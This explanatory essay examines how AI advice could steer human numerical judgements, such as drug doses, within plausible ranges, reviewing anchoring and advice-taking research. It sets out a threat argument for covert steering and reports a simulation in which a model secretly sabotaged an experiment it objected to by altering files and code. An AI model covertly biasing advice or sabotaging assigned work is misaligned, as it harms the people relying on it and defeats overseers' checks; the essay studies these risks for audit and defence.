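# How AI advice can steer human numerical judgements while staying within plausible ranges

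## What numerical steering is and how influence on a number is measured

People now ask AI systems for numbers such as drug doses, repair budgets, exam grades and the chance that a borrower will default. In most of these settings, a person sees the AI's suggestion and then sets the final figure. Numerical steering is a consistent shift of such suggestions in one direction that serves an aim of the adviser or whoever controls it. The concern in AI safety is that a system with its own aims could change outcomes this way while each suggestion looked reasonable on its own. No study has yet shown an AI system doing this for its own ends in real use, but researchers have measured parts of the process in psychology laboratories, experiments with professionals and tests of AI models.

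In a hypothetical case, a doctor reads a patient's chart and plans to give 100 units of a drug. The hospital's AI system suggests 110. The doctor reconsiders and gives 104.

The gap between the doctor's first figure and the suggestion, 10 units, is the advice distance. The doctor closed 4 of those 10 units, and that fraction is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (104 − 100) / (110 − 100) = 0.4

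A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the suggestion, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it. Suppose also that a competent colleague reviewing the chart would accept any dose from 90 to 115 without asking for a reason. That span is the plausible range, and it includes both 110 and 104. Since the range depends only on what reviewers would accept, a dose in it can still be worse for the patient than the one the doctor first had in mind.

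Whether 110 was a good suggestion is a separate question that requires a benchmark, such as the system's own best estimate or an independent standard. If the system's best estimate was 100, it added 10 units. If it does the same for patient after patient, its advice has a directional bias, which is a consistent shift away from the benchmark, whether or not anyone intends it. The bias equals the advice distance in this example, but the two can differ. If the system's best estimate had been 106, suggesting 106 would have led the same doctor to 102.4, so the 4-unit bias in suggesting 110 would account for only 1.6 units of the final dose. As long as the weight stays constant, the effect of a bias on the final number is the bias multiplied by the weight.

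### What the weight of advice captures and what it hides

In a judge-advisor experiment, psychologists ask a person for an estimate, show them advice, and then ask for a final estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports an experiment in which 27 students each estimated the flying distance between 60 pairs of European capitals. The students were told that the advice came from a strong earlier participant, but a computer produced it by moving each student's own first estimate up or down by 5 to 75 per cent. This let the experimenters control exactly how far the advice was from the first estimate.

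The weight varied with the distance between the advice and the first estimate. When the advice was closest, students kept their number in about 80 per cent of cases. That share fell quickly as the distance grew and was roughly stable from 20 per cent onwards, so the invented doctor's 10 per cent gap is in the range where the share was still falling quickly. Near advice also made students more confident in the number they already had, so a weight of zero can hide an influence on how sure the doctor is. The result also limits steering, because a nudge small enough to pass as agreement may often leave the estimate unchanged.

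The formula can give extreme weights when the first estimate and the advice are nearly equal. A doctor who starts at 109, receives advice of 110 and settles on 112 has a weight of 3. Schultze and colleagues limited all values to the range from 0 to 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed magnitudes up to 5, because people's final answers are sometimes more confident than the advice.

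Averages can also hide how individuals responded to advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people seem to decide first whether to respond to advice at all, and only then how far to move. Depending on the task, people changed between 34 and 54.5 per cent of their responses. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, distinguish between keeping the first number, adopting the advice and settling somewhere between. In their example, which resembles the doctor's, a first estimate of 150, advice of 163 and a final estimate of 155 give a weight of 0.38. But an average weight of 0.38 across many people could come from a group in which nobody compromised. If six doctors out of ten stay at 100 and four give 110, the mean dose is 104, the same as if all ten had moved to 104. A manufacturer selling the drug by the unit would earn the same either way. All these doses fall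 within the plausible range of 90 to 115, but a stricter reviewer who queried anything above 105 would stop the four doses at 110 and pass all ten at 104.

The measured weight of advice also depends on the method of averaging. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants forecast figures for an imaginary city. The participants received preset advice that the screen attributed to the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Averaged person by person, the weights were 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. Fitting a single weight per source to all the rounds gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, because that method gives more influence to rounds with a large advice distance. A reported weight of 0.4 for AI advice is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method used. Most such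 figures are still consistent with the observation by Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, that people tend to trust their own opinion more than the adviser's.

Often people see a suggestion before they have made their own estimate. If the doctor opens the order form and 110 is already in the box, the suggestion acts as an anchor, a number that someone sees before judging and that pulls their judgement towards it. Researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for that doctor without an initial estimate, so they show different numbers to different groups and compare the answers.

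### Why a number is harder to police than a yes or a no

No test will show that a dose of 104 was a mistake, whereas a blood test could show the mistake if the AI system had wrongly told the doctor that the patient had diabetes. Colleagues looking at the same chart might have chosen 97 or 105, so a dose 4 per cent too high is within the range of their ordinary disagreement. An adviser can make a numerical error small enough to stay within that range.

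Yes-or-no advice can also steer decisions while staying plausible, so the difference from numerical advice is one of degree. A system biased toward treating more patients could limit its extra "yes" answers to borderline cases, where experts already disagree. But each of those answers changes a whole decision, whereas a numerical adviser can shift every estimate slightly.

This difference also limits how much of the existing research applies. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that studies of AI advice have typically used systems that predict a label, which lets researchers score each person as accepting or rejecting it. Of the usual measures, only the weight of advice extends to numerical estimates. The invented doctor would count as rejecting the AI's suggestion if scored on whether the final answer matched it, even though the patient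 received 4 units more.

### Four explanations for the same pattern

Suppose an auditor finds that the system's suggestions for this drug tended to be high over a month. Random error could be the cause. An unbiased but noisy system overshoots for some patients and undershoots for others, so short runs of high values will occur by chance. The errors cancel out over enough cases.

Unintended directional bias does not cancel out. For example, a system trained on records from a hospital with heavier patients could recommend doses that are too high everywhere else. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI-written safety research, argues that where people cannot easily check the work, training on their feedback leaves behind the kinds of error that people do not spot. If the same holds for doses, a system that learned from doctors' approval could develop an unintended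 bias that stays within the plausible range and escapes notice.

The bias could also serve a vendor or operator. A company that earns money on each unit might tune its system to suggest slightly more, and the system would be doing what its owner wanted. Finally, the bias could serve an aim of the AI itself, but only if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

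Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks similarly, by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and warns that its groups overlap. Its definition of misuse covers a user who acts against the developer's intent, and misalignment covers an AI system that does so. A developer who skews its own product fits neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. Under that definition, the skewed product could count as misaligned with its users. For numerical steering, it is more useful to ask whose aim the shift serves.

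Even a deliberate shift can be benign. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) considers a person who overrates their own answers, and adjusts the AI's displayed confidence to compensate. An adviser can compensate in the same way when suggesting a dose. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the adviser chooses the suggestion that will bring the final number to a target, which may be the truth or an institution's objective. If an adviser believes the right dose is 104, and the doctor starts at 100 and gives advice a weight of 0.4, the adviser should suggest 110, because the doctor will move 40% of the way there and settle on 104. A dishonest adviser whose own best estimate is 100 could also suggest 110.

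So the suggestions alone will not separate these explanations. More cases can distinguish random error from bias, but identifying the aim takes other evidence, such as the vendor's instructions, the system's reasoning, or a test that changes who benefits while keeping the patients the same. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* when AI agents misbehaved in simulations. To judge whether a model had made a mistake or knowingly pursued its own goal, they looked at what it appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They also read its written reasoning, but cautiously, since it may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

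### The threat argument, claim by claim

The argument that an AI system could do serious harm through small numerical shifts needs all of the following to be true.

1. Suggestions move final numbers. Laboratory psychology and experiments with professionals bear on this.
2. People do not reject small shifts. The relevant experiments vary the size of the error or use a deliberately biased adviser.
3. Reviewers and audits miss them. This depends on the statistics of detection, on formal models and on how institutions actually check.
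4. Many small shifts add up to serious harm. Records of deployed systems bear on this, together with knowledge of how outcomes respond to the number in question.
5. Some system has both the ability and the aim. Only tests of the AI models themselves can address this.

The claim that suggestions shift people's numerical judgements has the most evidence, but advice does not change every decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people made much the same donation decisions whether they had talked to a language model, a human adviser or nobody. This may be because donations depend more on values than on estimates.

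Whether people reject bad advice seems to depend heavily on feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, paired people with an AI assistant on two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant went on to persuade them 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so being consistently wrong did not make the assistant less persuasive. The study did not test numerical judgements, but a slightly high dose rarely produces any feedback, so the doctor would be in a similar position to the participants who never learned the correct answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, would add to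 the problem for both the doctor and anyone reviewing the doctor's work.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how little a check against known totals can guarantee. Suppose a hospital knows that 40 per cent of its patients need a treatment, and gives an AI system an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 60 and 40 per cent. In the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need, but the system reports that nobody in that group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches the known total. The hospital then treats the whole of the larger group, none of whom need it. This worst case relies on large lies about a yes-or-no decision. A uniform rise in doses is easier to catch in one respect, because it changes the average, which a hospital can check if it has a trustworthy independent figure.

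The total harm from small excesses depends on how patients respond to them. Four extra units for each of 10,000 patients is 40,000 extra units sold, and the vendor's revenue grows in proportion. Harm grows in proportion only if each extra unit does a little damage. If a 4 per cent excess has no effect on patients, the total harm is zero however many patients there are. If a few patients are close to a dangerous threshold, nearly all the harm falls on them.

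The current evidence on ability and aim comes from simulations. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was asked to run and secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never interfered covertly in 200 combined runs. The researchers were deliberately searching for failures, and the model sabotaged the work by altering files and code. The result is evidence that a current model will sometimes act covertly on its own objection. The scenario did not test the different skill of shading a dose by a few per cent, consistently and within the range that doctors accept.

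## Laboratory experiments on anchoring

In the standard anchoring experiment, the experimenter asks a person whether some quantity is above or below a given number, and then asks for their best estimate of it.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known version in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. As Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, recounts, people who saw 10 went on to estimate 25 per cent, and people who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. The anchoring index divides the difference between the answers by the difference between the anchors:

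anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no influence, and an index of 1 would mean that the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. In this experiment, the answers moved a little over a third as far, even though participants had good reason to think the number was random.

The index resembles the weight of advice, but it describes two groups rather than any one person. It also doesn't show how much of the 20-point gap came from the high anchor pulling answers up and how much from the low anchor pulling them down. Researchers need a third group that sees no anchor to separate the two effects. This limitation matters for steering because the concern there is one number slightly above an honest one, rather than two numbers far apart.

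### How strong the pull is

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons between high and low anchors. The average Hedges' g was 0.825 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of answers within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that about 80 per cent of the high-anchor group answer above the low-anchor group's average. Schley and Weingarten found extensive bias towards publishing positive results, but the effect stayed large after they allowed for it.

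The value of g expresses the shift in standard deviations, so the same g can mean different shifts in units. If doctors' doses for the same patient had a standard deviation of 5 units, a g of 0.825 would be a difference of about 4 units. With a standard deviation of 20 units, it would be 16.5 units. The average also combines very different results, since about 94 per cent of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between studies.

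The anchoring effect was smaller or absent under several conditions. One was incidental anchoring, where people happen to see a number but never compare it with the quantity they are estimating. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* also found that this form does not hold up, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues came to the same conclusion. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two large preregistered attempts that found no effect from numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice. People read and consider the number an AI suggests, so these failures give little reason to think that AI advice won't anchor them.

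Anchors that people knew to be random also had less influence, as did anchors on a different dimension from the answer. Effects were smaller in studies that used debiasing (warnings or other attempts to correct the judgement) or paid participants for accuracy. But studies that pay participants may differ from others in many ways, so comparing them can't show that payment reduced the effect.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested these conditions more directly in a preregistered study of 1,968 people. More extreme anchors and cognitive load (a second demand on people's attention) strengthened the anchoring effect. Debiasing and making the anchor less informative about the right answer weakened it. Incentives made little or no difference. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, likewise found no clear effect of incentives across 53 studies of the prices at which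 people would buy or sell something. If money has so little effect, a doctor's wish to get the dose right may not be much protection either.

The result for diagnostic anchors suggests that an AI's number, which normally has some connection to the right answer, influences people more than the number from the wheel did. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their price studies, where the effect was larger when the anchor was not random. The overall effect in those studies was moderate and smaller than the early experiments had reported.

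The result for extreme anchors is compatible with small shifts in the anchor being just as effective per unit. Suppose the index is 0.36 for any pair of anchors. Anchors 10 units apart would then produce answers 3.6 units apart, and anchors 20 units apart would produce answers 7.2 units apart. The effect size doubles because the distance between the anchors doubles, while the effect per unit stays the same.

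### Why anchors pull, and what that means for a believable number

Classic anchoring experiments often use absurd anchors, such as a height of 610 metres for Mount Everest. An AI's suggestion within the plausible range is a different kind of anchor, and theories of anchoring differ on how it should work. Suppose again that the doctor would have chosen 100 units unaided and would consider anything from 90 to 115 reasonable.

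Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, move away from it in steps until they reach a plausible value. An anchor of 150 would leave the doctor at 115, the top of the plausible range. An anchor of 110 is already plausible, so the doctor would keep it. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) treats such cases as a limit of the theory, because someone who finds the anchor acceptable has no reason to adjust.

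According to the selective accessibility theory, considering whether 110 could be right brings to mind facts that fit a high dose, and those facts then shape the estimate. A believable number should work well as an anchor because the doctor can easily recall facts that support it. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported evidence for this in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), where incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. But later researchers failed to replicate a key result of the theory, and Röseler, Incerti and colleagues regard the theory as falsified in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025).

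According to the scale distortion account, an anchor changes how large other numbers seem. In an example from *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons), 1,000 pounds may sound reasonable for a giraffe until someone has just thought about 15 pounds. The distortion should matter little to the doctor, because 100 and 110 are so close. It should also disappear once the person considers another number on the same scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), people compared each of thirteen objects with its own random anchor, all on one scale, before estimating, and each anchor still influenced the estimate for its object.

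Lewis and colleagues proposed that people stay close to an anchor because a large adjustment feels extreme. Several of their experiments are unusually close to the AI case because they used an informative anchor, an expert's prediction of the total points in a basketball game (a typical prediction was 206). The last digit of each participant's phone number determined the largest change they could make. When the limit was 6 points, 44 per cent of estimates were at least 6 points from the prediction, compared with 57 per cent when the limit was 15. Phone numbers are unrelated to basketball scores, so the limit seems to have changed only how drastic a 6-point change felt. The pattern held in a later experiment where everyone saw the same scale and only the selectable answers differed. On this account, the doctor would hesitate to go far below 110, and an order form that allowed only small overrides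 could make the doctor more hesitant.

According to the noise account, anchors affect people more when their own judgement is vague, because more values seem acceptable to them. This fits the metastudy's finding that people who felt they knew more showed smaller effects. If this account is right, anchors have the largest effect on the quantities experts disagree about most, which are also those where a reviewer would accept the widest range.

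Röseler and colleagues tested whether insufficient adjustment explains anchoring by limiting how long people had to answer. If people adjust gradually away from an anchor, those with less time should give estimates closer to it. In one of their four preregistered studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of half or twice the true length. Estimates were about 1,567 kilometres longer after high hints than after low ones, but a two-minute limit on the task did not significantly widen that gap. In another study, with 368 people, a seven-second limit cut the average answering time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds but did not significantly change anchoring. Across all four studies, with 898 people, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

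This is good evidence against the theory that people adjust in steps in one direction and that time pressure cuts the process short, but it does not rule out adjustment theories in general. Participants with a time limit in the river experiment did not report feeling more hurried than the others, and the theory never specified how long a step takes. Röseler and colleagues expect some version to succeed, perhaps one in which people move back and forth. The metastudy's results also fit adjustment and noise better than selective accessibility. Its finding on cognitive load is not secure, though, because FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists a replication in which load did not change the effect.

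All these accounts allow some pull from 110, so for steering, their differences matter mainly for how large the pull is and how to reduce it. If anchoring is adjustment cut short, giving the doctor more time should help, but the time-limit studies suggest that it wouldn't. If the problem is selective memory, asking the doctor for reasons to give a lower dose should help. The format of the answer may also matter. In Röseler and colleagues' studies, anchoring weakened or vanished when people marked a visual scale or chose between two options, but it was robust when they typed a number, which is how people usually enter a dose or a budget.

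### Estate agents and lawyers

People guessing at river lengths have little knowledge to help them resist an anchor, but anchors can also influence professionals working in their own field. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave students and estate agents different listing prices for the same house, then had them tour it and estimate its value. Both groups gave higher estimates when the listing price was higher. Englich counts this among the studies in which professional experience did not reduce the effect.

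*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study, found an anchoring index of 67 per cent for estate agents, which means that two list prices $10,000 apart would produce valuations about $6,700 apart. Not all of that difference is error, because a seller's price can reflect real knowledge of the house.

Not every test with property professionals found a clear effect. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) gave some appraisers an anonymous expert's earlier valuation. Their valuations differed from the other appraisers' in the direction expected from anchoring, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier expert's valuation is more like an AI's suggestion than a listing price is, so this result deserves some weight.

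Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used numbers that participants knew were uninformative. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, junior lawyers read a realistic file on a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, in months on probation. The researchers had loaded the dice to give 3 or 9. Each lawyer judged whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then set a sentence. Although 79 per cent called the number irrelevant to their decision, those who had thrown 9 gave longer sentences than those who had thrown 3.

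The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* gives the averages as about 5 and 8 years, but the unit must be months, since Englich reports that the longest sentence was twelve months. The anchoring index would then be (8 − 5) / (9 − 3), or 0.5. Experienced judges and prosecutors took part in a companion experiment, though popular accounts often describe the dice throwers as judges. The instructions in the companion experiment stated that the demand was random, and the participants there also gave longer sentences after the higher number.

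Both 3 and 9 months were believable sentences. Judges in this research gave the shoplifting case anything from acquittal to fifteen months, so the dice shifted lawyers' sentences within the range of ordinary professional disagreement. Of the anchoring experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing steering within a plausible range, but it is small. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues list 52 participants for the dice experiment and 39 for its companion. They estimate the dice effect at 0.80 standard deviations, but their confidence interval, converted to the same scale, runs from about 0.2 to 1.4.

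The combined evidence from legal studies is stronger. Bystranowski and colleagues gathered 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. Decisions made after high and low anchors differed by 0.91 standard deviations. Decisions made with and without an anchor differed by 0.58 standard deviations, and this comparison better indicates what happens when a tool starts showing people a number. These studies also showed signs of publication bias, and they provided only preliminary evidence on whether legal expertise or the anchor's relevance changes the effect.

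According to Palo Alto University's account of the same meta-analysis, studies that first asked people to compare the quantity with the anchor did not find larger effects than studies that did not. A number about the case, such as a recidivism score in a defendant's file, may therefore be enough by itself to anchor a judgement. The effect also seemed to weaken, though not disappear, when anchors became absurdly high. An adviser who stays within the plausible range avoids this weakening.

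Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that the available measures do not reliably identify people who resist anchors. This makes it hard for an institution to protect itself by giving such people the final decision.

### Whether following an AI's number is a bias

A dose recommended by an AI usually contains some information about the right dose, whereas a dice roll contains none about the right criminal sentence. Collins therefore argues that following AI advice should not be called anchoring bias. Collins criticises an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the test, they reversed eight of its 36 predictions,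 and its accuracy fell to 58 per cent.

Workers who followed the reversed predictions did worse, but following them was reasonable given what the workers had been told. They could have avoided those mistakes only by ignoring the AI exactly when it was wrong, and they had no way of knowing when that was. Collins also points out that in a second experiment, whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones.

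The same argument applies to numbers. Suppose the doctor's errors and the AI's errors are independent and average out to zero. The most accurate way to combine the two estimates gives the AI this weight:

weight = (doctor's error variance) / (doctor's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the doctor and the AI both typically miss by 10 units, the weight on the AI's advice is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 110, the doctor should give 105, so the doctor who gave 104 moved slightly too little. If the AI typically misses by only 5 units, the weight rises to 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8 and the best dose is 108. Collins thinks too little anchoring is the more common problem, because people who adjust a good model's output often make it worse.

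The objection is largely right about the psychology, since people respond less to random and uninformative anchors, as they should if they treat numbers partly as evidence. But treating numbers as evidence doesn't protect people from steering, because the formula for the ideal weight assumes that the AI's errors average out to zero. If the system adds 10 units to every suggestion without the doctor knowing, a doctor using the ideal weight of 0.5 passes on 5 units, and one using 0.8 passes on 8. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The more accurate the system was before the bias, the more weight a doctor should give it, and the more of the bias gets through.

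Anchoring research suggests that a number can influence people even when they know it is worthless. The lawyers had thrown the dice themselves, and most called the result irrelevant. So if a hospital discovers a skew in its dosing system and warns its doctors, the warning may not cancel the skew's effect on their judgement. Hiding the system's number until the doctor has written down a first estimate may be safer, because the number then cannot influence that estimate.

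The research provides much less evidence about nudges of a realistic size. The wheel's anchors were 55 points apart and the river hints were half or double the truth, while the doctor's system is off by perhaps 10 per cent. Participants also lacked most of what people know about a real adviser, such as its record and its reasons. Röseler and colleagues came closer to real advice in one study by presenting each anchor as another participant's answer. They noted that this study was much like an advice experiment, except that participants gave no first estimate of their own.

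## Laboratory experiments on taking advice

In judge-advisor experiments, unlike most anchoring experiments, the person already has a number in mind before receiving advice. A doctor is in a similar position when they have a dose in mind and the system suggests another.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39 per cent of the way towards the advice. The strongest predictor of how far they moved was how the experimenters had described the adviser. People moved 32 per cent of the way when the description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. At these rates, a doctor who starts at 100 units and sees advice of 110 would end at 103.2, 103.7 or 104.8.

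These figures may be a little high. The data showed some signs of publication bias, and a correction for missing studies lowered the three weights to 29, 36 and 41 per cent. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

Once Bailey and colleagues accounted for the description, neither the accuracy of the advice nor payment for accurate answers predicted how much people used the advice. People could therefore give a hospital system with a reputation for expertise a weight near the top of this range, even if the doses it recommended had a directional bias. When the description was neutral, people moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts. Budgets and risk estimates are more like sales forecasts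 than questions with one correct answer.

### Why people favour their own number

Most people give advice a weight below 0.5, which would be the best weight if the adviser were independent and equally accurate. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, attribute this to people knowing the reasons behind their own estimate but usually not those behind the adviser's. Another explanation is that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice, so they treat an average adviser much like a bad one. That would fit the meta-analysis, which found no reliable difference between the weights given to neutral and low-quality advisers.

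Two experiments with AI advice give little support to the idea that people discount advice mainly because it comes without reasons. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, added a short rationale to an AI's investment recommendations for half of their participants. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, similarly added justifications to a chatbot's answers to exam questions. Neither addition detectably changed how far people moved towards the advice on average, though Zhang's justifications did help students tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

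People who favour their own number benefit less from good advice than they could. In one of Yaniv's earlier studies, people reduced their error by about 20 per cent by considering a single estimate from a random fellow student. Zhang likewise concluded that students would have scored better if they had trusted ChatGPT more. But favouring one's own number also reduces the effect of a biased adviser's error on the final estimate.

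### Near advice, far advice and the size of the shift

Earlier researchers believed that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. Yaniv sorted advice about the dates of historical events into near, intermediate and far, and found that people gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. Yaniv and Milyavsky showed 170 students two, four or eight other people's estimates of such dates, and the students largely ignored the estimates furthest from their own. Julia Minson and colleagues found that people were less likely to give advice more than half the weight when it was further from their own estimate.

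Schultze and colleagues argued that these studies had used categories too coarse to show what happens close to the first estimate. Besides the flight-distance experiment described earlier, they ran five more, on flight distances, the calories in food and historical dates, with advice up to 150 per cent away from the first estimate. In all six, the weight rose steeply with distance at first, then levelled off and tended to decline slowly. Their analysis of the combined data gives approximately this curve, where d is the advice distance as a percentage of the first estimate:

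weight = 0.013 + 0.101 × ln(d) − 0.0016 × d

Multiplying the weight by the distance gives the shift in the person's estimate.

| Advice distance | Predicted weight | Predicted shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 5.7% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 20% |
| 150% | 0.28 | 42% |

The percentages are approximate, partly because the experiment on dates measured distance against people's typical error instead. The weight peaks at a distance of about 64 per cent, but its decline beyond that was not statistically significant in the combined data. The shift keeps growing with distance throughout, and doubling the distance from 10 to 20 per cent more than doubles the shift.

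In these data, a small nudge moves people less than a large one, both in total and per unit of distance. An adviser who cared only about moving the number would therefore choose a large nudge, and the reason to choose a small one would be to avoid notice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), in which people compared their own ranking with an AI's, gives some evidence of this trade-off. The distance between the two rankings was related to every measure of how much people changed their decision. People also judged more distant advice to be less right, but this correlation was only −0.23, so distant advice seems to have kept much of its credibility.

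Advice with a small bias can still be far from the doctor's own dose. Suppose an unbiased system would have suggested a dose 20 per cent above the doctor's, and a biased one suggests 25 per cent above. According to the curve, the doctor's shift grows from 5.7 to 7.5 per cent. The 5 points of bias add 1.8 points to the dose, about twice the effect of a 5 per cent bias when the unbiased system would have suggested the doctor's own dose. No experiment has tested this directly, but the calculation, which is based on an average curve, suggests that a small bias has more effect when the unbiased advice would already have differed from the doctor's dose.

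Advice close to a person's own estimate makes them more confident, which can do harm even when they don't change the estimate. Most people are already overconfident, and according to *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, an adviser who agrees with them can make this worse. If the right dose is 100 and a biased system suggests 110, a doctor who first thought of 109 will feel more confident in a dose that is 9 units too high, whereas an unbiased system would have shown the doctor the gap.

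### Declining, adopting and compromising

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies differed widely, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three earlier datasets, including one from Schultze and colleagues, and found three peaks in the weights people gave to advice. In his model, people first choose whether to decline, adopt or compromise, which takes little effort, and only those who compromise go on to the harder step of averaging.

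A change in advice can have opposite effects on whether people use it and how much weight they give it. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had students estimate how much of a news article a human had written. Students were more likely to use advice that was further from their own estimate, but gave it less weight when they did. The adviser's reputation also seems to affect whether people use advice. In one of Schultze and colleagues' experiments, people ignored moderately distant advice in about 20 per cent of trials when they thought the adviser was competent, and almost twice as often when they did not.

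The same split explains why advice close to people's own estimates has so little average effect. If 80 per cent of people ignore advice that is 5 per cent above their own estimates, the average estimate can't rise by more than 1 per cent, even if everyone else adopts the advice in full.

*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* found that Chinese participants took more advice than German ones, mainly because they were more willing to average the advice with their own estimate. Bailey and colleagues found no link between individualism and advice taking across their datasets, so it is too early to say that steering would work better in some countries than in others.

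### Estimating before or after seeing the advice

*Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) reports five studies comparing people who made an estimate before receiving advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates were close to it. This complicates the case for having doctors write down a dose before they see the system's, which anchoring research suggests they should do.

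This "push-away" effect can occur together with anchoring, although the two seem like opposites. Suppose ten doctors see a suggested dose of 110 before thinking about the dose themselves, and five adjust down to 105 while five adjust up to 115. Their average is 110, even though none of them is close to it. Ten doctors who first wrote down 100 and then moved to 104 would average only 104. For steering, the average matters more than how many people land near the suggestion, so the push-away result on its own doesn't show that seeing the advice first is safer.

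Writing down an estimate first also gives people a number of their own to favour, and it leaves the hospital with a record of what its doctors would have done without the system. Both advantages depend on the first estimate staying independent of the system, which becomes less certain the longer someone works with it.

### Learning about an adviser, and from one

Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, tested whether advice on one question changes people's first estimates on later questions. In one of their three experiments, 189 students estimated flight distances between capitals. After ten practice questions without advice, they answered twenty more with the same adviser throughout, a different adviser each time, or no adviser. Across the three experiments, advice made people's later first estimates more accurate, particularly when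 the advice was good, even when they had no information about the adviser's accuracy.

The proposed explanation is recalibration. People whose estimates are repeatedly lower than the adviser's start to estimate higher, which helps when the adviser is accurate. The experimenters also raise the possibility of negative learning, in which someone with a single poor adviser picks up that adviser's bias.

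If doctors learned a bias this way, the weight of advice would understate the system's influence. Suppose the system always suggests 110 for a certain kind of patient, and each such case moves the doctor's own first dose a tenth of the way towards 110. After ten patients, the first dose has risen from 100 to about 106.5, and with a weight of 0.4 the final dose is about 107.9. An auditor would still measure a weight of 0.4 and see the system adding only 1.4 units, because the other 6.5 are now part of the doctor's own estimate. The rate of learning here is invented, and real doctors have training and guidelines that help keep their doses stable. But a hospital that used first estimates as its benchmark would want some from before the system was introduced.

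People can tell very good advice from very bad advice even without feedback, apparently because very bad advice looks implausible. They cannot use this clue to detect a bias that stays within the plausible range.

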